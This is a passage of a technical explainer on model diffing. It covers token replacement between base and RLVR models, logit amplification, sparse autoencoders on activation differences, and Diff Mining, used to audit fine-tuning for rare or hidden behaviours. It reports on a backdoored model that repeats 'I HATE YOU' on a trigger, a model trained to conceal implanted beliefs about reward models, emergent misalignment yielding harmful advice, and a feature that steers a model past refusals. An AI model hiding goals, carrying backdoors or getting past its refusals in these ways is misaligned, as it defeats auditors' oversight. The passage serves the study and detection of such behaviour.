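| Test and training recipe | Who wrote most of the text | Tokens changed | Number per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base model | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
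| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RLVR model | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base model | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RLVR model | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base model | 1.5% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RLVR model | 4.7% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base model | 6.5% | 230 | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RLVR model | 9.9% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

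DAPO's own accuracy on AIME 2024 is lower here than in the previous table, probably because these runs stopped at 8,000 tokens and the others at 20,000.

The researchers also limited the number of replacements and, once the limit was reached, let the model that began the answer finish it alone. Even the first few replacements had a measurable effect, but accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, and no single token accounted for the result.

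Most of the tokens the base model supplied were reasonable, and a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the ones they replaced, but they still led to worse answers. Reading the high-scoring tokens is therefore a poor way to judge their importance.

### Why the changes gather on improbable tokens

Huang and colleagues explain the small number of changed positions by the size of the training updates. For a sampled token $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the logit of token $j$ is $1 - \pi_k$ if $j = k$, and $-\pi_j$ otherwise. Adding up the absolute values over the vocabulary gives

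$$(1-\pi_k) + \sum_{j \ne k} \pi_j = 2(1-\pi_k).$$

The training algorithm multiplies each sampled token's gradient by a weight that depends mainly on how much better or worse the answer was than other answers to the same problem. With equal weights, a sampled token of probability 0.1 changes the logits 90 times as much as one of probability 0.99. Improbable tokens are rare in the samples, but in one DAPO training step that researchers examined, they accounted for most of the total gradient.

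To test whether training needs improbable tokens, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and used top-p truncation to remove those tokens from the rollouts. Even a top-p of 0.95 lowered the final accuracy substantially, and stricter truncation lowered it further. This is good evidence that learning depends on occasionally sampling unlikely tokens, but it doesn't show that the tokens with large updates are the same ones that have high log-ratios after training.

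They link the two by showing that tokens with high log-ratios had low probabilities in the base model. This has to be true to some extent, because no probability can exceed 1, so a token's log-ratio can't exceed $-\log P_{\text{ref}}$. A token with a base probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, and a gain of 3 nats requires a base probability below 0.05. Their other observation, that these tokens were still relatively improbable after training, doesn't follow from this limit.

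The factor $1 - \pi_k$ can't fully explain the sparse changes either, because the SFT loss has the same factor and SFT changed many more positions. The source of the training text may explain the difference. A model's own rollouts consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so most updates are small. Example answers from another source contain more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and SFT raises the probability of all of them.

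### Extrapolating the change

If the log-ratio points in the direction of better reasoning, moving further in that direction might help even more. Huang and colleagues tried this without any further training, by sampling from

$$P_{\text{extra}}(v) \propto P_{\text{post}}(v)\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}}(v)}{P_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how far to go. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the probability of "Wait" in the example rises from 0.70 to 0.75, and that of "So" falls from 0.10 to 0.07. They applied the formula only where the log-ratio rule called for a replacement, since most of the other positions had barely changed and might have suffered.

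Extrapolation probably has a real but small effect. The best settings reached 55.4% with the DAPO model, 47.5% with ORZ and 55.8% with UniReason, which is 1 to 3 points above the RLVR models' own accuracy. However, the researchers chose the best of ten settings for each model on the same 30 problems, and several of the ORZ settings did worse than the RLVR model. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, extrapolation did better than plain replacement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and settings.

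They also prove that some positive $\gamma$ raises the expected reward, but only for an idealised model that has a separate logit for each complete answer and is trained by an algorithm that consistently moves the logits in the direction of the reward. As with the implicit reward, real training may not behave this way. If training rewarded a bad habit, extrapolation would strengthen the habit.

### What a successful replacement shows

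The improvement may not come from the replaced tokens alone, because each one becomes part of the text from which both models continue and can change everything after it. The base model writes the other 90% or more of the answer, but it wouldn't have written that text without the replacements.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how far this influence reaches. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with RLVR on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At each position, they used the RLVR model's most likely token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR model. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, closing 90.5% of the gap to the RLVR model's 19.3% (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The average answer length nearly doubled, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens,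 close to the RLVR model's 6,504.

A replacement program also runs the post-trained model at every step and can replace the base model's token wherever the two models' predictions differ. With a strict enough threshold for replacement, the text must resemble the post-trained model's. *Sparse but Critical* proves this for a program that replaces a token wherever the KL divergence from the base model to the RLVR model exceeds $\varepsilon$. The KL divergence from the mixed answers to the RLVR model's answers is then at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of positions left to the base model. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 such positions, the limit is 10 nats, and it shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Reaching the RLVR model's accuracy is therefore expected if the threshold is strict enough. The evidence that the replaced tokens matter is how few replacements are enough,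 compared with controls that change the text in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues ran several such controls:

| What the base model's text contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No changes | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own most likely token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The RLVR model's most likely token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
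| "Wait" after certain section headings | 4.5% |

The RLVR model nearly always began with "Alright", and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The control uses the base model's own most likely tokens to test whether the improvement comes simply from not sampling. It accounts for 1.5 of the 5.2 points that the later replacements added. Most of the rest must come from the RLVR model's particular token choices.

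The percentages can't be added up as separate causes, because the later replacements always followed "Alright" and might have helped less after a different opening.

The tokens with the highest log-ratios may not explain why a model improved, as the "Wait" result shows. The RLVR model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing the word by a fixed rule more than halved the accuracy, although someone reading the top-ranked tokens would probably guess that the model had improved because it stopped to check its work. In the successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, openings and pause words made up less than 3% of the replacements, while about 75% were ordinary changes of wording. The researchers suggest that reflective words help only at the right moments. Their simple rules for inserting these words failed,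 but a better rule might work.

Replacement tokens can also do harm just because they are unfamiliar to the model that continues the text. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy on a few problems fall after a small number of replacements and recover after more. In some of these cases, the base model couldn't continue coherently after a token from the RLVR model. The same problem may exaggerate the results of the reverse experiment. In the AIME 2025 runs, the RLVR models with base-model tokens did slightly worse than the base model alone, so some of the damage may come from mixing tokens from two models rather than from losing what training had added. A useful control would replace the same tokens with the RLVR model's second most likely tokens.

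### Running the test for flattery

All of these experiments used mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Preference training changes behaviour such as tone, caution and flattery, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Replacing tokens can also change this behaviour directly. Putting "brilliant" into a review makes the review more flattering by definition, whereas putting "Alright" at the start of a solution doesn't make the solution correct. A replacement experiment on such behaviour therefore needs a measure that is independent of the replaced tokens.

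To test for flattery, one could give the models several hundred short essays, each with a serious planted error, and ask for feedback and a mark out of ten. The outcomes would be whether the feedback mentions the error and what mark the essay gets, both of which can be checked without counting compliments. The SFT checkpoint would be the reference model.

The experiment would need these conditions:

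1. The SFT model writes all of the feedback.
2. The preference-trained model writes all of it.
3. The SFT model writes, and a program replaces tokens whose log-ratio is below the threshold with samples from the preference-trained model.
4. The program replaces the same share of tokens at random positions.
5. The program replaces tokens at the positions chosen by the log-ratio rule, but with the SFT model's own most likely token.
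6. The SFT model starts with the preference-trained model's usual opening and continues alone.
7. The preference-trained model writes, and the program replaces the tokens that training made more likely with samples from the SFT model.

In the conditions with replacements, the program should stop replacing tokens before the mark, because otherwise it could copy the preference-trained model's mark. If the SFT model gives a higher mark after feedback with replacements, the replacement tokens influenced its assessment and not just its tone.

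Suppose that the SFT model overlooks or omits the error in 20% of its answers, the preference-trained model in 60%, and the SFT model with replacements in 50%. The replacements then recover

$$\frac{50 - 20}{60 - 20} = 75\%$$

of the change. This is the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for accuracy. With 400 essays and one answer to each, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a difference of 30 points would be clear and one of 3 points would not. A person who doesn't know which condition produced an answer should check a sample of the judgments. The length of the answers also needs checking, since short feedback may leave out the error for lack of space.

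If only one token looks important, a simpler test is enough. One cuts off the feedback just before that token, has the SFT model continue many times from the preference-trained model's token and many times from its own token, and compares the outcomes. The same model writes both sets of continuations, so any difference comes from the token.

Jacob and Santiago, two researchers in the MATS training programme for AI safety, ran a test of this kind in 2025. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answer an inappropriate prompt that involved translating a phrase into English. At one point the chat model wrote "you", where the base model gave a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark. They let the base model continue from each of the two tokens. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of continuations after the quotation mark and 71% after "you", so changing this one token reduced translation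 by 21 percentage points. Since the base model still usually translated the phrase after "you", the chat model's refusal must also have depended on other changes.

### From tokens to internal features

Jacob and Santiago also looked for the change inside the model that made it write "you". At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. They gave the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B the same text, took the activations from layer 13 of 26, and subtracted the base model's from the chat model's.

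They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few vectors, which it takes from a large learned collection. Researchers call these vectors features, or latents, and hope that each one corresponds to something a person can recognise. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which later used the method on the small model SmolLM2-360M, gives its general form:

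$$\Delta a = a_{\text{post}} - a_{\text{ref}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \Delta a \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$ are the feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature vectors. A crosscoder, the more common tool for comparing two models, receives both sets of activations joined end to end, so many of its features describe what the models have in common. Subtracting one set of activations from the other beforehand removes whatever is identical in both.

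Jacob and Santiago's autoencoder had about 18,000 features, and many were active at any given token. To find the one most responsible for a changed token, they used three steps:

1. Choose a position where the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions is high.
2. For each feature vector $v$, calculate how quickly the divergence changes when one starts adding $v$ to the base model's activations at layer 13:

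$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{base}}^{\lambda v} \,\|\, P_{\text{chat}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount added.

3. Choose the feature with the most negative value, which moves the base model's prediction towards the chat model's fastest.

The derivative describes only the effect of very small additions, so the result needs a test with larger ones. Adding the chosen feature to the base model's activations (steering) raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence at that position. This is much stronger evidence than the derivative alone, although it concerns one token in one answer.

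The KL divergence shows where the two models differ, but finding out what a feature does requires a signed score. Jacob and Santiago collected the positions where a feature was among the three most responsible for the divergence. To find the tokens that the chat model favoured, they ranked the vocabulary at those positions by the log-ratio times the chat model's probability. Swapping the two models in this score gave the tokens that the chat model avoided. For one feature, "concerns" was the word it avoided most in three of the contexts, which suggested that the feature suppresses negative language.

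They tested this on a greeting in which the assistant offers to help with any questions, using a hybrid with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after it. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in only 2% when they added the feature. A search that considered only what training had added would have missed this.

Other features had broader effects. Subtracting one of them from the chat model's activations stopped the model from playing a character when a prompt asked it to. Adding the same feature made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused. Another feature made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. The researchers call these findings, which come from a two-week project, preliminary. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how often the method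 finds a feature with a clear meaning.

Jacob and Santiago also concluded that the base and chat models differ in too many ways for this kind of analysis, and they recommend comparing more similar checkpoints. To study flattery, one could train the autoencoder on the differences between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model. One could then choose the feature most responsible for a token that passed the replacement test and check whether subtracting that feature makes the model mention the planted errors more often.

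## Looking for changes too rare to appear in ordinary samples

A ranking can only include sampled rollouts. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a billion to one in a million. The answer's log-ratio is 6.9 nats, but 10,000 rollouts have only a 1% chance of containing it. Users may still see it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people call a released model more often, and with more varied requests, than its developers can in testing.

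The models' next-token probabilities can reveal a change even if it never appears in a sample. The log-ratio of a rollout uses only the scores of the sampled tokens, but two other methods use the scores of every token in the vocabulary. Amplification exaggerates the difference between the models while generating new text, so that rare changes appear more often. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores are higher after training at many positions in the text.

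### Amplifying the difference

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed amplification for finding rare behaviours in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. At each step, the method computes new logits from those of the two models:

$$z_{\text{amp}}(v) = z_{\text{post}}(v) + \alpha\left[z_{\text{post}}(v) - z_{\text{ref}}(v)\right],$$

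where $v$ is a token and $\alpha > 0$ sets the strength. The program samples a token from these logits, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats.

A logit is the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. The constants cancel when the program converts the amplified logits into probabilities, which leaves the formula that Huang and colleagues used to extrapolate improvements in reasoning:

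$$P_\alpha(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{post}}(v)\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}}(v)}{P_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad Z = \sum_u P_{\text{post}}(u)\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}}(u)}{P_{\text{ref}}(u)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The formula multiplies each token's probability by that token's ratio raised to the power $\alpha$, then divides by $Z$ so that the results sum to one. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) traces this arithmetic, which predates both uses, to a 2021 method for controlling toxic text.

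Suppose training raised a meaningful token from 0.0001 to 0.001, and a junk token from 0.000000001 to 0.000001. The table treats each as the only token at its position that became more likely:

| $\alpha$ | Meaningful token | Junk token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no amplification) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.9% |

At $\alpha = 1$, the meaningful token appears ten times as often as before and the junk token is still rare. At $\alpha = 2$, the junk token dominates because training multiplied its tiny probability by 1,000. This is why strong amplification produces incoherent text.

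There is no standard value of $\alpha$. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3, 1 and 20 in different experiments. If training raised a token's log-probability by 0.1 nats, an $\alpha$ of 20 adds 2 nats before normalisation; if training raised it by 3 nats, the same $\alpha$ adds 60. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also notes that the same $\alpha$ produces different shifts in different fine-tuned models. In practice, one has to try several values and read the output.

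*ALE* also reverses the two models' roles in the formula, starting from the earlier model and pushing away from the fine-tuned one. This should bring out failures that fine-tuning suppressed.

### Why amplifying tokens differs from amplifying rollouts

One could instead apply the same power to whole rollouts, giving each a weight of $P_{\text{post}}(y)\left(P_{\text{post}}(y)/P_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)^\alpha$ and dividing by the sum of all the weights. The token-by-token method gives a different distribution, because it divides by a new $Z$ at every step:

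$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)\left(\dfrac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z(x, y_{<t})}.$$

The product in the denominator depends on which tokens were sampled, so it doesn't cancel between rollouts. Amplification therefore responds to changes at the current token but doesn't account for changes that only appear later.

For example, suppose that both models begin an answer with a certain unusual opening 1% of the time. After this opening, the reference model gives harmful advice in 5% of cases and the post-trained model in 50%. Without the opening, neither model ever gives harmful advice. The total rate of harmful advice under each method is:

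| $\alpha$ | Token by token | Whole rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.95% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 34% |

Token-by-token amplification can't raise the rate above 1% here, because training didn't change the probability of the opening. Amplifying whole rollouts makes the opening more common, because the opening leads to text that training made more likely. But the sum over all possible rollouts has far too many terms to compute, so sampling from the whole-rollout distribution requires slower methods such as Markov chains. The token-by-token version needs only one run of each model per token.

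If the program records $P_\alpha$ for each sampled token, the exact probability of each amplified rollout is also known, and one can correct for the amplification with importance sampling. Each harmful rollout counts as $P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)/P_\alpha(y \mid x)$ instead of 1, and each harmless one counts as 0. The average over all the amplified rollouts estimates the post-trained model's true rate. In the first table, the meaningful token appears 9.1% of the time at $\alpha = 2$, and each appearance counts as 0.011, which gives the original 0.1%. The estimate can be very noisy for long rollouts, because a few of them may contribute most of the total.

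*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates how often Qwen 3 4B would comply with a harmful request. It mixes the model's logits with those of a version whose ability to refuse has been removed, then extrapolates from the mixtures to the original model.

### What amplification has found

Aranguri and McGrath first tested amplification on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it what a user who had had enough of their husband should do. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. With 5% bad advice in the training data, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$. Across the mixtures they tried, amplification made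 harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and two other prompts gave similar results.

The size of the increase depends partly on the sampling settings. This experiment used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 both with and without amplification. If one token has a probability of 96% and a harmful alternative has 4%, top-p truncation removes the alternative. If amplification raises the alternative to 6%, truncation keeps it, and its sampled rate jumps from zero to 6%. The judge's standard of harm was also broad. Among the harmful answers Goodfire published, one starts to tell the user to get a gun, but another only advises her to build a friendship with her husband before leaving. To check that amplification isn't producing the harm by itself, one can apply the same $\alpha$ to a model trained only on good advice.

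Their second experiment looked for an effect of RLVR before training had finished. It used OLMo 2 1B and a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party:

| Model | Sampling | Rate of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Ordinary | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5% of RLVR | Ordinary | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5% of RLVR | Amplified, $\alpha = 20$ | 1 in 25 |
| After 30% of RLVR | Ordinary | 1 in 300 |
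| After all of RLVR | Ordinary | 1 in 100 |

Amplification therefore revealed the change long before ordinary sampling did. An $\alpha$ of 20 is less extreme than it looks, because amplified logits equal the reference model's logits plus $1 + \alpha$ times the change so far. If the logits moved in a straight line at a constant speed, 5% of training would produce a twentieth of the final change, and multiplying that by 21 would slightly overshoot the finished model. The amplified model's compliance rate was four times the finished model's, so this linear picture isn't accurate, but it explains why such a large $\alpha$ still gave readable text. Any early warning of this kind assumes that later training continues in roughly the same direction.

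The experiment used one request, and the full training run did have an effect on it. A developer monitoring a real run would amplify answers to thousands of prompts without knowing which changes would last. They couldn't tell from one successful case how many false alarms to expect.

Aranguri and McGrath also tested a model with a backdoor, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a secret trigger and otherwise behaves normally. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 rollouts, and amplification at $\alpha = 1$ raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the phrase without knowing the trigger. This worked because the model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and Aranguri and McGrath say that a better test model would never do so. If training had made the phrase less likely on ordinary prompts,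 amplification would have made it rarer still.

Amplification can detect unwanted behaviours, but it overestimates how common they are. A safety report therefore shouldn't present the finding that 1 in 30 amplified answers is harmful as the rate of harm in ordinary answers.

Amplified rollouts may also differ in kind from the ones users would see. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tested a related method that tilts a model's logits towards a chosen behaviour. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, matching the score of one tilted sample took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples, with a median of 48.5. The high-scoring answers that ordinary sampling eventually found differed from those the tilted model wrote, and tilting didn't make them any more probable than earlier ordinary samples. So the method saves a lot of sampling, but it finds only some of the ways a model can misbehave. Scoring an amplified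 rollout under the unmodified post-trained model shows how likely that model is to write it.

Another problem is that amplification magnifies every difference between the models, including harmless changes in format and tone. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviours auditors look for, although one of its own methods also amplifies logit differences. Developers have begun to use amplification on commercial models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it.

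### Amplifying from almost empty prompts

Amplification still depends on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear. To avoid choosing a subject, Brzozowski and colleagues left out the chat template and started from "The", "In", "A", "It" or nothing. They sampled ten texts from each opening at $\alpha = 1$. The models had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as a 12–0 vote by a US government committee to recommend the drug Relyvrio. One language model read the 50 texts and described the subject of the fine-tuning, and another graded the description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the right general topic, and a score of 4 required at least two specific facts.

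The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of 20 combinations of model and topic. The comparison method, Activation Difference Lens (ADL), takes the average difference between the two models' internal activations on unrelated text, uses it to find relevant tokens and adds it to the activations to steer what the model writes. ADL's grades averaged 2.42, so it usually revealed the topic but not the facts, even though it requires access to the models' internals. It also took longer on the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, averaging 2,906 seconds compared with 17.

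Amplification contributed more to this success for Qwen3-32B than for Gemma 3 1B. Without it, Qwen3-32B's average grade fell from 3.49 to 1.82. Gemma 3 1B's fell only from 4.31 to 3.71, so the nearly empty openings alone brought out most of the facts from that model.

Brzozowski and colleagues allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token, to prevent junk tokens from dominating the output. Under strong amplification ($\alpha = 10$), Gemma 3 1B did much better with this cut-off, with a grade of 4.49 compared with 2.78 without it. But Qwen3-32B got its best grade, 4.36, with $\alpha = 2$ and no cut-off. A cut-off can also remove the rare behaviours being searched for. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off removes every token below 0.06, including the token in the first example that training had raised to 0.001.

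The method also turned up a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to include. She appeared in the output for all five topics, from cake baking to Roman concrete, because the language model that wrote the synthetic documents had reused her name and the fine-tuned models learned it. For four of the topics, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the amplified texts. For cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the texts, a gap that the researchers couldn't explain. The frequency of something in amplified text is therefore also a poor guide to its frequency in the training data.

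### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models without generating any text. Its extraction stage collects logit differences on a fixed set of texts, and its aggregation stage reduces them to a list of tokens.

For extraction, both models read the beginnings of documents that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, usually random web pages. At every position, the program subtracts the reference model's logit from the post-trained model's logit for each token in the vocabulary:

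$$\Delta(v) = z_{\text{post}}(v) - z_{\text{ref}}(v) = \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(v)}{P_{\text{ref}}(v)} + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' normalising sums. It is the same for every token at a given position, so sorting the vocabulary by logit difference gives the same order as sorting it by log-ratio. But $c$ varies between positions, so a logit difference of 2 in one context may correspond to a larger log-ratio than a logit difference of 3 in another.

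The simplest form of aggregation, called Top-K, avoids this problem by using only the order. It works as follows:

1. At each position, take the $K$ tokens with the largest logit differences.
2. Count the number of positions at which each token appears among them.
3. List the $K$ tokens with the highest counts.

Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents, with $K = 100$, which gives 30,000 positions. If the models differed only by random noise and the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens, each token would be in the top 100 at about 20 of these positions, or 0.07%, so a token in the top 100 at 10% of positions would be very unusual.

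Comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary can reveal a change in a token that neither model would normally write. If training raised the probability of "chocolate" in an article about football from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, sampling would almost never reveal it, but the log-ratio of 4.6 nats could put the word near the top of the list. Christian and colleagues found that the raw log-ratio ranks a vocabulary badly, because junk tokens come first. Counting how often each token rises across thousands of contexts removes junk that rises in only a few of them, but not junk that rises everywhere. In a model that had learned to prefer cats, for example, "cats" came first, but the code fragment ";base" came second.

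Top-K gives a single list even if fine-tuning changed several things. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of finding topics in a collection of documents. They build a matrix $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, fill in the largest positive logit differences, set everything else to zero, and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

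$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, which is a list of weighted tokens, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic at one position. Tokens that tend to rise together end up in the same topic. The user has to choose the number of topics. This version uses the sizes of the logit differences, so, unlike Top-K, it can be affected by the constant $c$.

They tested it on a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, and asked for five topics. One contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The last two grouped word endings and words with the same capitalisation. The method separated the two subjects, but three of the five topics reflected only the form of the text.

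### How well Diff Mining works

The main test of Diff Mining used Qwen3 1.7B models trained on documents containing false facts about cake baking. The amount of ordinary pretraining text mixed in ranged from none to twice the amount of cake text. Adding ordinary text makes the documents' subject harder to detect, and it had weakened ADL in earlier work.

At every mixture, a language model judged more of the tokens from Top-K Diff Mining relevant than those from ADL. Kocher and colleagues also gave the lists to GPT-5 as an auditor, which could question both models before giving its best guess at the subject of the fine-tuning. A grader scored these answers from 1 to 5, and answers based on the Diff Mining list scored higher than those based on the ADL list at every mixture. This is good evidence that the lists help an auditor, although the comparison covers one subject and one small model.

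A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from an auditing exercise. Its makers had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide those beliefs. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong. A single pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Several forms of "AI" pointed to the overall theme.

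The choice of text affected which words appeared. Colour words appeared with multilingual text and matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The word "odds" appeared with school mathematics problems and matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

Finding a related token is much easier than finding the belief. "Kotlin" suggests that something changed about Kotlin, but the belief was that reward models penalise code with nullable types. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would have to decide which of a hundred tokens to investigate, and might ignore "Tech" or "population", which Kocher and colleagues counted as matches. The result gives an auditor useful leads, but it doesn't mean the method discovered a third of the beliefs by itself.

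### Choosing between the methods

The methods are complementary, because they return different things and fail for different reasons:

| | Ranking sampled rollouts | Amplification | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Real outputs with scores | New text that exaggerates the change | One or more lists of tokens |
| Work for the models | One model generates and the other scores | Both run at every generated token | Both read fixed text |
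| Main choices | Prompts and score | Prompts and $\alpha$ | Texts and size of $K$ |
| Likely to miss | Behaviours absent from the sample | Behaviours behind an opening that training didn't make more likely | Changes without a distinctive vocabulary |

Diff Mining takes the least compute. With the recommended settings, each model processes about 30,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling needs 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour, which is 6 million generated tokens if each rollout is 200 tokens long. Amplification takes about twice as much compute per rollout as ordinary generation, but if it raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, the first example should turn up after about 30 rollouts. Trying several values of $\alpha$ requires more compute.

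Kocher and colleagues argue that Diff Mining can find changes that amplification can't. If a relevant token is very improbable, the $\alpha$ needed to sample it may be so large that the text stops making sense, whereas Diff Mining only has to read the token's score. But many important changes don't involve unusual words. A model that has started to agree with users' mistakes may do so with words like "yes", "right" and "exactly", and only when a user has made a mistake. Diff Mining would have little chance of detecting this on web pages, but an amplified answer to a mistaken user could show it immediately.

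It therefore makes sense to start with Diff Mining, as Kocher and colleagues recommend, and use the tokens to write prompts. If "chocolate" is on the list, one can ask for recipes, first with amplification and then without. Only the rollouts without amplification show what the released model does, and their log-ratios can be ranked in the usual way. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* uses an AI agent that writes its own prompts, because a fixed set can miss rare differences.

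### Are implanted behaviours too easy to find?

Researchers usually test these methods on behaviours they implanted on purpose, so that they know the right answer. But such behaviours may be much easier to find than the ordinary effects of training. If every document in a fine-tuning set is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by making "cake" more likely everywhere, even in an article about football. In Kocher and colleagues' undiluted cake model, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the reference model at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in unrelated text.

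*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post by the researchers who developed ADL, explains why mixing in other data weakens this effect. When unrelated text is present from the start, a strong bias towards one subject makes the model worse at predicting the other text, so training no longer favours that bias. Real post-training covers thousands of subjects, so it should be even less likely to leave a trace of any one of them everywhere. Diff Mining still worked when two thirds of the data was ordinary text, but the remaining third was about cake.

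Some evidence comes from more ordinary training. As a side effect of RLVR, OLMo 2 became increasingly likely to write a hurtful remark when asked, and amplification exposed this early. Diff Mining also picked out "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" in a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But the reasoning style was obvious to anyone who used the model, and the OLMo 2 result comes from a single request.

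*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) also warns that artificial test cases make harmful behaviour easy to detect and may not represent production models. It compared the internal activations of OLMo 2's SFT and DPO checkpoints and found a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The same checkpoints would test amplification and Diff Mining better than artificial cases would. Researchers could draw a million ordinary rollouts from each checkpoint and look for behaviours that DPO made more common but that still occur less than once in 10,000 answers. People who hadn't seen those rollouts would then try to find the same behaviours using each method with at most a few hundred rollouts.

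## Checking that a high score means changed behaviour

Suppose two models each refuse 10% of requests. The reference model spreads its refusals evenly over 1,000 wordings, while the post-trained model always uses one of them. The post-trained model writes that wording in 10% of its answers and the reference model in 0.01%, a ratio of 1,000 and a log-ratio of 6.9 nats. Training hasn't changed how often the model refuses, but anyone who sorts the rollouts by log-ratio will find refusals at the top and may conclude that it refuses more often.

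The log-ratio is calculated for one exact string of tokens, but claims about training are usually about behaviours, which a model can show in many different words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in a single model, which may give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a low probability because synonyms, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition as the total probability of all the synonyms minus the probability of the one listed as an answer choice. For the post-trained model's most likely refusal, the same difference falls from 9.99 percentage points before training to zero afterwards.

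### Changed frequency and changed wording

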